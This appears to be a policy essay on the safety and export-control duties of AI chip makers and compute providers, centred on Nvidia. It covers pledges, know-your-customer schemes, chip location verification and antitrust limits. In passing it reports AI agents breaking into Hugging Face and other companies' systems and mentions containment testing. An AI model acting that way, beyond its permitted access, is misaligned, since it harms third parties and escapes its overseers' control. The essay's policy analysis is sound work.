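The framework applies to Nvidia's model files, the software packages that contain them, the websites where people can try them, and AI built into machines such as robots and cars. It does not cover chips that Nvidia sells to other companies. Graphics processors appear only as a way of running tests faster. Simkin and colleagues do suggest know-your-customer checks, but for heavy users of Nvidia's models rather than chip buyers.

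The framework would also be hard to extend to chips. Simkin and colleagues reject the amount of compute as a measure of a model's risk because they think the model's purpose, abilities and independence are better guides. That is reasonable for a company assessing its own model, but a chip maker may know none of those things about a customer's model. It does know how many chips the customer ordered. Under a framework for sales, a chip maker would have to start with the size of the order and the identity of the buyer, and then ask who had checked the buyer's precautions.

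### The accord of September 2026

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a system of government review of models before release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days, but that the government did not plan to publish the rules. Her sources indicated that the system left out open models. Nvidia releases open models, so it may have agreed to a review that seldom applies to it.

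The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is public. It is a single page with four layers of control for companies that develop and deploy the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
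2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

Jensen Huang signed the "Super Intelligence" safety accord for Nvidia, alongside executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. AMD's Lisa Su, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Huang has since resigned, but Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories committed their companies, so the pledge still applies under his successor. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

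It is unclear what the accord requires Nvidia to do. In the 2025 framework, Simkin and colleagues stated that Nvidia was not developing any frontier models, which they defined as models that surpass the most advanced ones in existence. If that is still true, and the accord uses "frontier" in the same way, Nvidia has no models to which the four layers of control it agreed to would apply. Under a looser definition, they would apply to Nvidia's best models. The auditor would not look at an order for 50,000 chips under either definition.

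A chip maker could still adapt the four layers to its sales. It could write rules on which orders need a closer look and have an internal team check that sales staff follow them. An outside auditor could examine a sample of the largest orders, including any that went ahead after a warning, and report to the board committee. This would cost Nvidia very little, and it would partly address the concern about a private company judging its customers, because an outsider would review the company's decisions.

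Under the accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have promised to work with an outside auditor, so Nvidia could also ask these customers for the auditor's conclusions before it delivers a very large order. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common auditor or testing method. A developer could therefore pick a lenient auditor, and Nvidia would have trouble comparing reports. But the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Nvidia could propose a standard report at those meetings.

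### Have companies kept their promises?

The most thorough evidence concerns the White House commitments of 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, using only information the company had published. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

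The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, Apple came last with 13%, and Nvidia got 50%:

| Promise | Nvidia | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangers | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Sharing information | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Protecting model weights | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
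| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Research on harms to society | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Using AI for major problems | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Total | 15 of 30 (50%) | 20 of 30 (67%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |

Nvidia's score is generous. It received all four points for marking AI-generated content because its main model at the time produced no pictures or sound. Without those questions, it would have 11 out of 26 points, or 42%. But it did better than Amazon and Microsoft on testing for dangers, partly because it had taken part in a public contest to find flaws in AI models.

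Wang and colleagues gave Nvidia its single point on the promise to research harms to society for "advancing AI safety research", citing a free software toolkit it had developed to keep chatbots within set rules. The toolkit may well be useful, but a company can evidently earn full credit for this promise without paying an independent researcher anything. The researchers also mention Nvidia's gift of computing time to the US research resource pilot, but they did not count it as sharing information with the government, since it gives officials no information about the risks of Nvidia's models.

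These scores measure only what companies disclosed. Nvidia may have protected its model weights carefully and had good reasons not to disclose how. Companies had not agreed to publish evidence, except under the promise on public reporting. Many of the promises are also so vague that the researchers had to decide what would count as, for example, protecting children. A high score does not show that the pledge changed anything, because a company may already have been doing the same things.

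The paper also reports two average scores for protecting model weights, 17% and 23%, because it gives Palantir, a data analysis company, zero in the text and full marks in the table. This discrepancy doesn't affect the figures for suppliers.

In its current risk framework, published after the study's cut-off date, Nvidia promises to restrict access to the weights of any model that shows frontier abilities. This would probably earn no points by the study's standards, because the researchers denied Meta a point for announcing an intention without evidence that it had acted on it. The newer pledges are even harder to assess. Outsiders cannot test compliance with August's unpublished rules. Under the accord, auditors report to a company's board, and their findings need not be published.

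Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, publicly verifiable and suited to each company's place in the supply chain. They found it odd to ask companies that mostly don't develop models to protect model weights better. For the same reason, it is odd that none of the eight promises asked of the world's largest seller of AI chips is about selling chips.

### What voluntary pledges can achieve

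The best argument for voluntary pledges is that governments can obtain them quickly. The accord came less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, and few legislatures could have passed a law in that time. Companies also know more than legislators about which tests work. Wang and colleagues add that a voluntary approach lets companies try different methods and apply one set of practices across countries with different laws. That flexibility matters when the technology is changing so fast that a detailed rule might be outdated before it took effect.

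Pledges can also survive a change of government. President Biden's executive order on AI ended soon after he left office, but nobody cancelled the commitments companies had made to him.

The case against such pledges is that a company can break one without penalty, keep only part of it, or interpret it so loosely that it requires nothing, and may still enjoy the public's trust. Secrecy makes this worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, objected to the August arrangement, saying that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally favours lighter regulation, feared instead that officials were creating a licensing system in secret. If he is right, companies may feel unable to refuse a "voluntary" rule that no legislature has approved.

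A pledge probably works better when the company loses little by keeping it. A company can publish a safety report whatever its competitors do, which may be why all three suppliers in the table score well on public reporting. A promise to turn away a reckless developer is much harder to keep, because a rival that has made no such promise can take the order. Voluntary pledges are therefore least reliable for conduct that only a supplier can offer, such as refusing to sell hardware.

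A promise to fund research falls between the two. Each supplier would prefer the others to pay, but any of them can donate without waiting for the rest or losing customers to a competitor. Such a promise would also be easy to make precise. Nvidia's gift to British researchers already has a stated amount and period, while none of the six arrangements has both.

The six signatories of the accord expect that its measures may eventually become law. A law that copied the accord's four layers would bind developers but still require nothing of a company as a seller of chips.

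## Should suppliers help governments see how their hardware is used?

Companies that sell or rent AI hardware have information about developers, such as how many chips they have and how long they have been using them. Without it, a government would have to take the developers' word. Sharing some of this information would cost a supplier much less than funding research, and wouldn't require it to judge anyone's safety plans. In late 2026 the US government and Nvidia both moved quickly towards closer monitoring of AI chips to enforce export controls on China. Some of the same methods could also help with safety.

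### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues want compute providers to act as intermediaries between developers and regulators. Companies in other industries already do this. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, banks look for money laundering, and some makers of synthetic DNA screen their customers. A compute provider would have four roles:

- **Securer:** it protects its data centres and its customers' models from attackers, including thieves who want to copy a model.
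- **Record keeper:** it keeps basic information about how much compute each large customer uses, so that officials can trace a model to its developer after an incident.
- **Verifier:** it checks who the customer is and whether some of what the customer has reported is true.
- **Enforcer:** it restricts or cuts off customers that break the rules, and shuts down a system that is out of control.

Customers want good security anyway, and providers already keep most of the necessary records for billing. Enforcement is much more contentious, because losing access to compute could ruin a developer. A provider should be free to cut off a customer on its own in an emergency, such as when an AI agent is attacking other companies from the provider's machines. In other cases a regulator should decide, and the customer should be able to appeal.

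A provider can recognise a training run without reading the customer's files. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they constantly exchange data. A finished model in public use tends to run on smaller groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with the number of users. These patterns don't show what the model is learning or how the developer has tested it.

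Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually fill part of this gap. In such a system, the hardware runs a program in a sealed area and produces a signed statement of what it ran. A developer could then prove, without showing the provider its model, that it had run a particular safety test. This would need more research, which suppliers are well placed to do.

### Following one training run

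Suppose a developer wants to rent 30,000 H100s for 100 days to train a new model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most large models. The provider can estimate whether the run will reach it:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers that developers often use in training. If the chips average 40% of that speed, the run is just over the threshold:

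30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million = 1.04 × 10²⁶

Under a know-your-customer scheme like the one Heim and colleagues propose, the provider and the government might handle the run as follows:

1. Before signing the contract, the provider establishes the customer's legal identity, its owners and the source of the money. A company that registered last month and has no staff gets more questions than a well-known developer.
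2. The provider works out the most computing the order could deliver. At full speed, that is 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so the run might cross the threshold and the provider opens a record.
3. During the run, the provider measures how hard the chips are working and checks that the pattern looks like training.
4. The provider tells the government who the customer is, when the run took place and roughly how much compute it used. It doesn't hand over the model or the training data.
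5. Officials compare this with the developer's own report. If the developer reported half as much compute, or nothing, they ask why.
6. If the developer refuses to explain and the law allows it, the regulator orders the provider to suspend the service.

At October's market price of $2.74 an hour, the developer would pay about $197 million for the chips. A few days of staff time for the checks would add almost nothing to that, although the fixed cost of running such a scheme would be a bigger burden for a small provider than for Amazon. Most customers would never notice the scheme. For example, a university group that rented eight H100s for a year would use about a thousandth of the threshold.

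A developer could try to avoid being recorded by splitting the run equally among three providers. Each would calculate a maximum of about 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and so would not open a record. Training across distant data centres is slower and harder, but a developer with something to hide might accept that. The government could respond by setting the threshold for keeping records far below the threshold for reporting, so that officials could later combine the providers' records.

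Developers that own their data centres are a bigger problem. Google trains models on its own chips, so it would be keeping records on itself. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover internal use, so that a developer can't avoid them by not counting itself as a customer. But the government would again be relying on the developer's own account, unless an outside auditor could inspect the records.

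The scheme would also reveal little about well-known developers. People already knew that OpenAI trains large models, and a record of its training would not have shown that its agents would break into Hugging Face. The scheme would be more useful for finding unknown developers and for checking the figures that known developers report.

### From the 2024 proposal to the 2026 rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed part of such a scheme, a rule requiring American compute providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The rule left out domestic customers, whom Heim and colleagues wanted to include because an American developer can also build a dangerous model.

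The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty, but the identity checks were also based on an earlier order from 2021.

In November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, issued a different rule on rented compute. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop foreign companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Such rented compute makes up about two-fifths of China's total, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*.

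The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies to far smaller customers than the 2023 order did.

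Suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether any of their customers come from restricted countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a supplier has "knowledge" of something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre refuses to provide the information, regulators will presume the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

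The rule is a practical answer to the objection that a chip maker cannot see beyond its direct customers, because it gives the chip maker a strong reason to find out how its hardware is used and the data centre a strong reason to answer. A similar presumption could apply to safety. If a developer refused to say whether anyone had tested its containment, the supplier could not later use its own ignorance as an excuse.

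But the rule's questions are about who owns the customer and where it is based, so a reckless American developer could rent 30,000 H100s in Norway without being asked any of them. ChinaTalk also points out that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the US, so Chinese companies might rent from those near Washington instead, which it calls the "Northern Virginia problem".

The bureau may not have had the authority to issue the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services, apparently because it thought it needed that power. If a court found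 that the bureau lacked the authority, suppliers would have questioned their customers under a rule the government had no right to make. This uncertainty is a good reason for Congress to settle the matter with a law, but it doesn't justify suppliers ignoring the rule in the meantime.

### What customers would give up

Developers can reasonably dislike these schemes. A competitor can use the size and timing of a training run to estimate when a new model will be released. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to developers and also build their own models, so a customer may not want its provider to study its work more closely than billing requires.

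However, the provider already has most of this information, so the main change is that the government would receive some of it too. A law could forbid the provider's own AI teams from seeing the records, limit what officials may use them for and require the government to delete them after a few years. If officials wanted to see the customer's code or data, they could apply to a court.

People who worry about government surveillance may reply that such limits tend to weaken. Heim and colleagues cite one precedent that supports this worry, the laws requiring telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' activities. The EU's highest court struck down the EU's version in 2014, largely because it covered practically everyone. A scheme for a few dozen companies with training runs costing $100 million or more would be far less intrusive and would cover very few private individuals.

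It might be hard to keep the scheme that narrow. If better methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, the government would have to either lower the threshold and monitor more customers or miss some of the models it was worried about. Legislators could at least require a public vote before any reduction in the threshold, so that officials could not gradually extend the scheme to ordinary researchers.

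### How to locate a chip

A chip maker can't watch how its customers use chips they own, but it may be able to establish where the chips are. The most promising method of location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, nobody can answer with an old recording. The server then calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

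maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 5 milliseconds after contacting it, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply, however good its connection was.

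A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can delay the reply from a chip that is where it should be. A chip that doesn't reply might be in China or in storage. And if smugglers managed to extract a chip's secret key, they could move the chip elsewhere and leave a computer in Singapore to reply in its place. The method is therefore good at clearing honest owners but only moderately good at finding stolen chips.

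*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared location verification with alternatives such as inventory tools and video inspections. It found that a central system of signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious cases, would be the most robust option, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. The report also warned that location verification has serious weaknesses that had received too little attention. The method's main benefits would be to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive.

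Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. If so, the basic technology works. But Alphabet controls the buildings where it keeps those chips, whereas Nvidia would have to track chips that belong to customers, a few of whom might try to deceive it.

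Location signals don't reveal what a customer is computing, so they raise fewer privacy concerns than records of training runs. But collecting them is dangerous, because a precise register of the world's AI data centres would interest thieves and foreign armies. For export control, though, officials usually need to know only which country a chip is in. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers, which would also mean that chip makers don't have to report on their own customers.

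### The Chip Security Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Foster had told Reuters that he wanted rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill kept the tracking but would not let anyone disable a chip, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026) notes.

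The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central requirement of that version: within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to ensure that every covered chip sent abroad had a "chip security mechanism". The department would choose the mechanism, which could be a location signal or regular inspections of the buyer's site. Chip makers would also have to report credible information that someone had diverted their products, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

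Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones. A dishonest buyer that knew when the inspectors were coming could borrow chips to fill its racks, or hide others. This criticism is sensible, and it is a reason to prefer signals, which a server can send at any moment. Rehman also thinks the bill's one-year deadline is too long, but it is a maximum, and a system that smugglers soon learned to cheat would be worse than one that arrived slightly later.

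By early December the bill had a good chance of becoming law. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Her sources were anonymous, the final text was not yet public, and Congress still had to vote on the whole package.

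Leaders also agreed to attach two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other chip makers from selling Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Negotiators had softened the other bill, the MATCH Act, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than being banned from doing so.

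### How Nvidia changed its position

Nvidia spent much of 2025 denying that its chips contained hidden controls. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned the company at the end of July and claimed, citing unnamed American experts, that it had mature technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips. Nvidia replied in an August blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips had no such features and should never have them.

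In the post, Nvidia mainly argued against kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. It said such a switch would give hackers a single point to attack. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for officials that the US government promoted in 1993. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. But Nvidia accepted software that monitors equipment if customers knew about it and consented.

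This did not rule out a tracking tool, and that December Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But on 12 November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own representatives had responded to technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

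Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The two statements could both be true, because an association speaks for many companies and Nvidia may find tracking easier than a smaller chip maker would. Still, if Foster's account is right, Nvidia let its trade association raise public doubts that its own engineers did not share. A company that cooperates with legislators should at least correct that impression.

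By then the pressure on Nvidia had grown. American and Singaporean authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore compute provider that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, had smuggled some of them to China. Megaspeed denied breaking export laws. Nvidia told data-centre operators in November that non-Chinese companies must account for at least 51% of their business, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. This limited whom the operators could serve, although Huang had said a month earlier that Nvidia did not run other people's companies.

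Huang said in October that he would cut off a reckless developer. He resigned in November, but the board reinstated him 11 days later, on 23 November, so this is again the view of the serving chief executive. On 30 November, the day before House committees were due to question him, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI compute, to use Fleet Intelligence if they are based outside the United States. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* called the announcement a major policy shift.

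Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the company had created a chief compliance officer role and supported legislation to give the new remote-access rule a firmer legal basis. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a modest number given that Nvidia and its partners had planned to install up to 120,000 in Britain alone by the end of 2026.

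Smugglers have an incentive to avoid or tamper with a tracking tool, so its effectiveness depends heavily on the consequences for customers that don't use it properly. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. Threatening to withhold future chips would not deter a customer that already has all the chips it wants.

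In prepared testimony before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang called export compliance essential to national security and said Nvidia had a team working to keep its technology away from bad actors, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). He also told senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies first. Senator Jim Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill to require this. Huang said he did not know the bill's details.

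Nvidia changed its position when Congress was close to changing the law anyway. Tracking is still useful, whatever the company's motives. The new policy may also have been good business, because a version of Fleet Intelligence might satisfy the Chip Security Act without any change to the chips. As Eastland describes it, the Act would accept "inventory monitoring" as well as location tracking. But the episode is weak evidence of what Nvidia would do for safety without the threat of legislation.

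### Chips that need permission to run

Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027. According to Infobae, owners would need a licence to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to check its licence before connecting. Foster (2025) outlined similar ideas in the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, proposing time-limited licences for chips and an international system for granting them.

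Such a system could do much more for safety than a location signal. If every advanced chip needed a new digital permit each month, a regulator could withhold permits from a developer that continued a dangerous experiment after a court had ordered it to stop. The chips would then shut down, even in a data centre the developer owned. This would let governments act against chips the maker had already sold, when the maker's own leverage is weakest.

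Nvidia's objection to kill switches is a good objection to this permit system. Someone who stole the key for issuing permits might be able to keep illegal chips running, and someone who disrupted the permit service might shut down legal ones everywhere. A hostile government could also use the system to punish a company or country it disliked. Engineers could reduce these dangers, for example by dividing the key among several organisations and allowing a long grace period after a missed renewal. But the grace period would also give a reckless developer more time to run chips without a valid permit.

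Nvidia weakens its case by listing CT scanners, air-traffic radar and games consoles among the machines that use its processors, because a law could exempt them and apply only to advanced chips in large data centres. However, hospitals and airports rent computing from such data centres, so the exemption would not fully protect them.

Its objection is also much weaker against the Chip Security Act. To help verify its location, a chip can sign a random number without giving anyone the power to switch it off or read its data. Any extra software may contain flaws, but companies could fix these through the regular updates they already make to chips in large data centres. Someone who rejects licensing because of the security risks can therefore support location verification without contradiction.

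Foreign customers might not accept American officials tracking chips they have paid for, let alone deciding whether those chips run. Heim and colleagues think any lasting international scheme would have to address the concerns of governments outside the United States. It might help if those governments collected information about data centres themselves and shared only what an agreement required. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

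### Export control is not safety research

Both the November rule and the Chip Security Act are meant to control who gets advanced chips. Such controls may also make AI safer by keeping powerful models away from a rival state's military, as many supporters of export controls think, but a chip in a permitted country with a permitted owner can still be used to train a model that its developer can't contain.

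| Scheme | Whom it covers | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| US proposal of January 2024 | Foreign customers of American compute providers | The customer's identity, and whether it is training a highly capable model |
| Heim and colleagues' proposal | Foreign and domestic customers with very large training runs | The customer's identity, the kind of work and the compute it uses |
| US rule of November 2026 | Companies from China and other restricted countries | Who owns the customer and how much compute it can use |
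| Chip Security Act | Buyers outside the United States | Whether someone has diverted the chip |

Only the two schemes at the top of the table would give a government much information about the development of dangerous models, and neither was in force in December 2026.

Nvidia's new policies show that a chip maker can learn and do more than the neutrality objection suggests. It can ask about its customers' customers, inspect their sites and set conditions on whom they serve. Nvidia also plans to have a team carry out a "national security risk evaluation of products, services and customers", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. An AI agent that breaks into other companies' systems is arguably a national security risk, so the team could reasonably check whether the largest customers have had their containment tested. But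 Nvidia announced the team as part of its work on export controls, and there is no sign yet that the team will check containment.

Safety would also be harder to check than a chip's location or owner, because experts may read the same test results and disagree about whether a developer's precautions are adequate. A supplier can report how much compute the developer used, but someone else has to judge whether the model is safe.

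Lawmakers' inquiries in December gave another reason not to leave everything to the supplier. After they interviewed Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, Representative Gregory Meeks said the company had "no real person in charge" of complying with export controls. Meeks said Huang had named Teter as that person, but Teter had said it wasn't him. This is one critic's account of closed interviews, and Nvidia says it has a team for export compliance. Even so, the company is only now appointing a chief compliance officer, four years after the first major controls on its chips.

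A supplier also earns money from the customers it is supposed to check. When the Commerce Department sent Nvidia its proposed conditions for selling H200 chips to China in early 2026, Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments and passed their views to officials, according to a congressional summary described in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The department replied that it has long discussed licence conditions with applicants, and it is unclear whether it adopted any of the changes they suggested. Consulting the companies that a rule will affect is normal, but officials need their own source of information if the company advising them would lose sales because of the rule.

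For safety, the government could start by having compute providers report training runs above a high threshold, whether by their own AI teams or by any customer, American or foreign. Chip makers could give the same regulator a confidential list of their largest orders. If a company had bought 50,000 chips and reported no large training runs, the regulator could ask it why, and an outside auditor could check the answer. This would be simpler than tracking every chip. Nvidia already has the sales records it would need, and it would not have to add anything to its chips.

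## Would obligations harm competition?

Nvidia already has the records and staff for most of what people ask of suppliers and could easily afford the rest, but a compute provider with 40 employees could not. Safety duties might therefore leave customers with fewer suppliers, and the survivors could charge more and would have more power over AI. Some requests carry much more of this risk than others.

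### Small suppliers and fixed costs

Part of the cost of checking customers rises with their number, but much of it is fixed. A compute provider needs a compliance officer, legal advice, record-keeping software and an annual audit whether it has ten large customers or a thousand. Suppose these cost $2 million a year, and that two providers each make a profit of 10% before paying for them:

| | Large provider | Small provider |
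|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Fixed cost of compliance | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.002% | 4% |
| Cost as a share of profit | 0.02% | 40% |

Even if the large provider spent 50 times as much because it had more customers to check, it would lose only 1% of its profit. The small provider would have to raise its prices by about 4% to earn what it did before, and some of its customers would then switch to the large one.

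The cloud market is already concentrated. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at two-thirds. But his plan to make the market more competitive also includes know-your-customer checks for cloud companies, so he evidently thinks such checks are compatible with competition.

Obligations are compatible with competition if they apply only above a certain size. Heim and colleagues expect their proposal to have little effect on competition because it covers only providers that can support very large AI projects, and customers whose work costs tens of millions of dollars or more. A provider running 2,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed would need about four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a safety rule could exempt that provider with almost no loss of coverage.

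A threshold gives a provider just below it a reason to stop growing. Legislators could reduce this incentive by phasing in the duties, or by having the regulator run an identity-checking service that small providers could use for a modest fee.

Large companies may prefer rules that don't exempt small competitors. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was talking about developers, but the same suspicion is reasonable when a very large compute provider campaigns for customer checks. One test of its motives is whether it also supports exempting its small competitors from those checks.

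### A chip maker that chooses its customers

If a dominant chip maker sets safety conditions, it partly decides who may build advanced AI. Competition law limits how it can use that power, though it doesn't forbid every refusal to sell.

In the United States, Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation, which means gaining or keeping monopoly power by excluding rivals rather than by having a better product. Otherwise, a company can generally choose its customers. Nvidia could probably legally refuse to sell to a developer that had failed a containment test, because losing a customer does not protect its position in the chip market.

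A chip supplier would face greater antitrust risk if its safety conditions happened to penalize customers for buying from competitors. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), the Supreme Court ruled against an Ohio newspaper that refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station. A chip supplier's safety policy would look very similar if developers that also bought Google's TPUs kept failing it.

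The Justice Department is already asking how Nvidia decides who gets scarce chips. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that investigators have explored whether Nvidia offered larger allocations to customers that also bought its networking equipment and its processors based on technology from the start-up Groq. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that they have also asked whether Nvidia pressured customers. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing. Still, they show why outsiders might distrust a safety condition. If Nvidia made a customer wait for chips, the customer would have trouble finding out whether this was because of its test results or because it had bought another company's networking equipment.

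European law is stricter about dominant companies. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a company to be dominant but prohibits it from abusing its position, for example by imposing unfair terms or treating similar customers differently. In a case decided in 1991, the nail gun maker Hilti had tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails in its guns, arguing that those nails were dangerous. The court replied that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to eliminate products it considers unsafe, because that is the job of public authorities, and that Hilti had never asked them to act.

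Hilti wanted to sell more nails, whereas Nvidia would usually gain nothing by losing a developer's business. But Nvidia also releases AI models and owns stakes in some developers, so a competitor it refused to supply could claim that its case was much like the Hilti case. Nvidia would be in a better position if it took its concerns to a regulator first, applied one published rule to everyone and let an outside auditor judge the results.

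Compute providers often have a worse conflict of interest. Ramzanali points out that the parent companies of the three largest providers supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the businesses that use their clouds. If Google's cloud division refused to serve a developer whose model competed with Gemini, few people would believe that safety was the only reason. He proposes a legal duty of neutrality for cloud companies. Such a duty would need a safety exception, perhaps limited to emergencies and to refusals that a regulator had approved.

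Refusals would also hurt small developers most. A leading developer can sign a contract with Google or AMD, but a start-up may have no other supplier, and it is much less likely to be training a dangerous model. A chip maker's conditions should therefore have a size threshold too, so that they apply only to very large orders.

### When suppliers agree on conditions

A chip maker that sets conditions alone may lose sales to one that doesn't, so suppliers would find it easier to adopt them together. Suppose Nvidia, AMD and Google agreed that none of them would deliver more than 10,000 chips to a developer that had failed an independent containment test. The developer could no longer avoid the limit by switching from one of them to another. But competitors would be agreeing on whom to supply, and cartel law exists largely to prevent such agreements.

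Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. The paper discusses developers that agree to pause their work, but suppliers that jointly refuse to supply a customer face similar risks.

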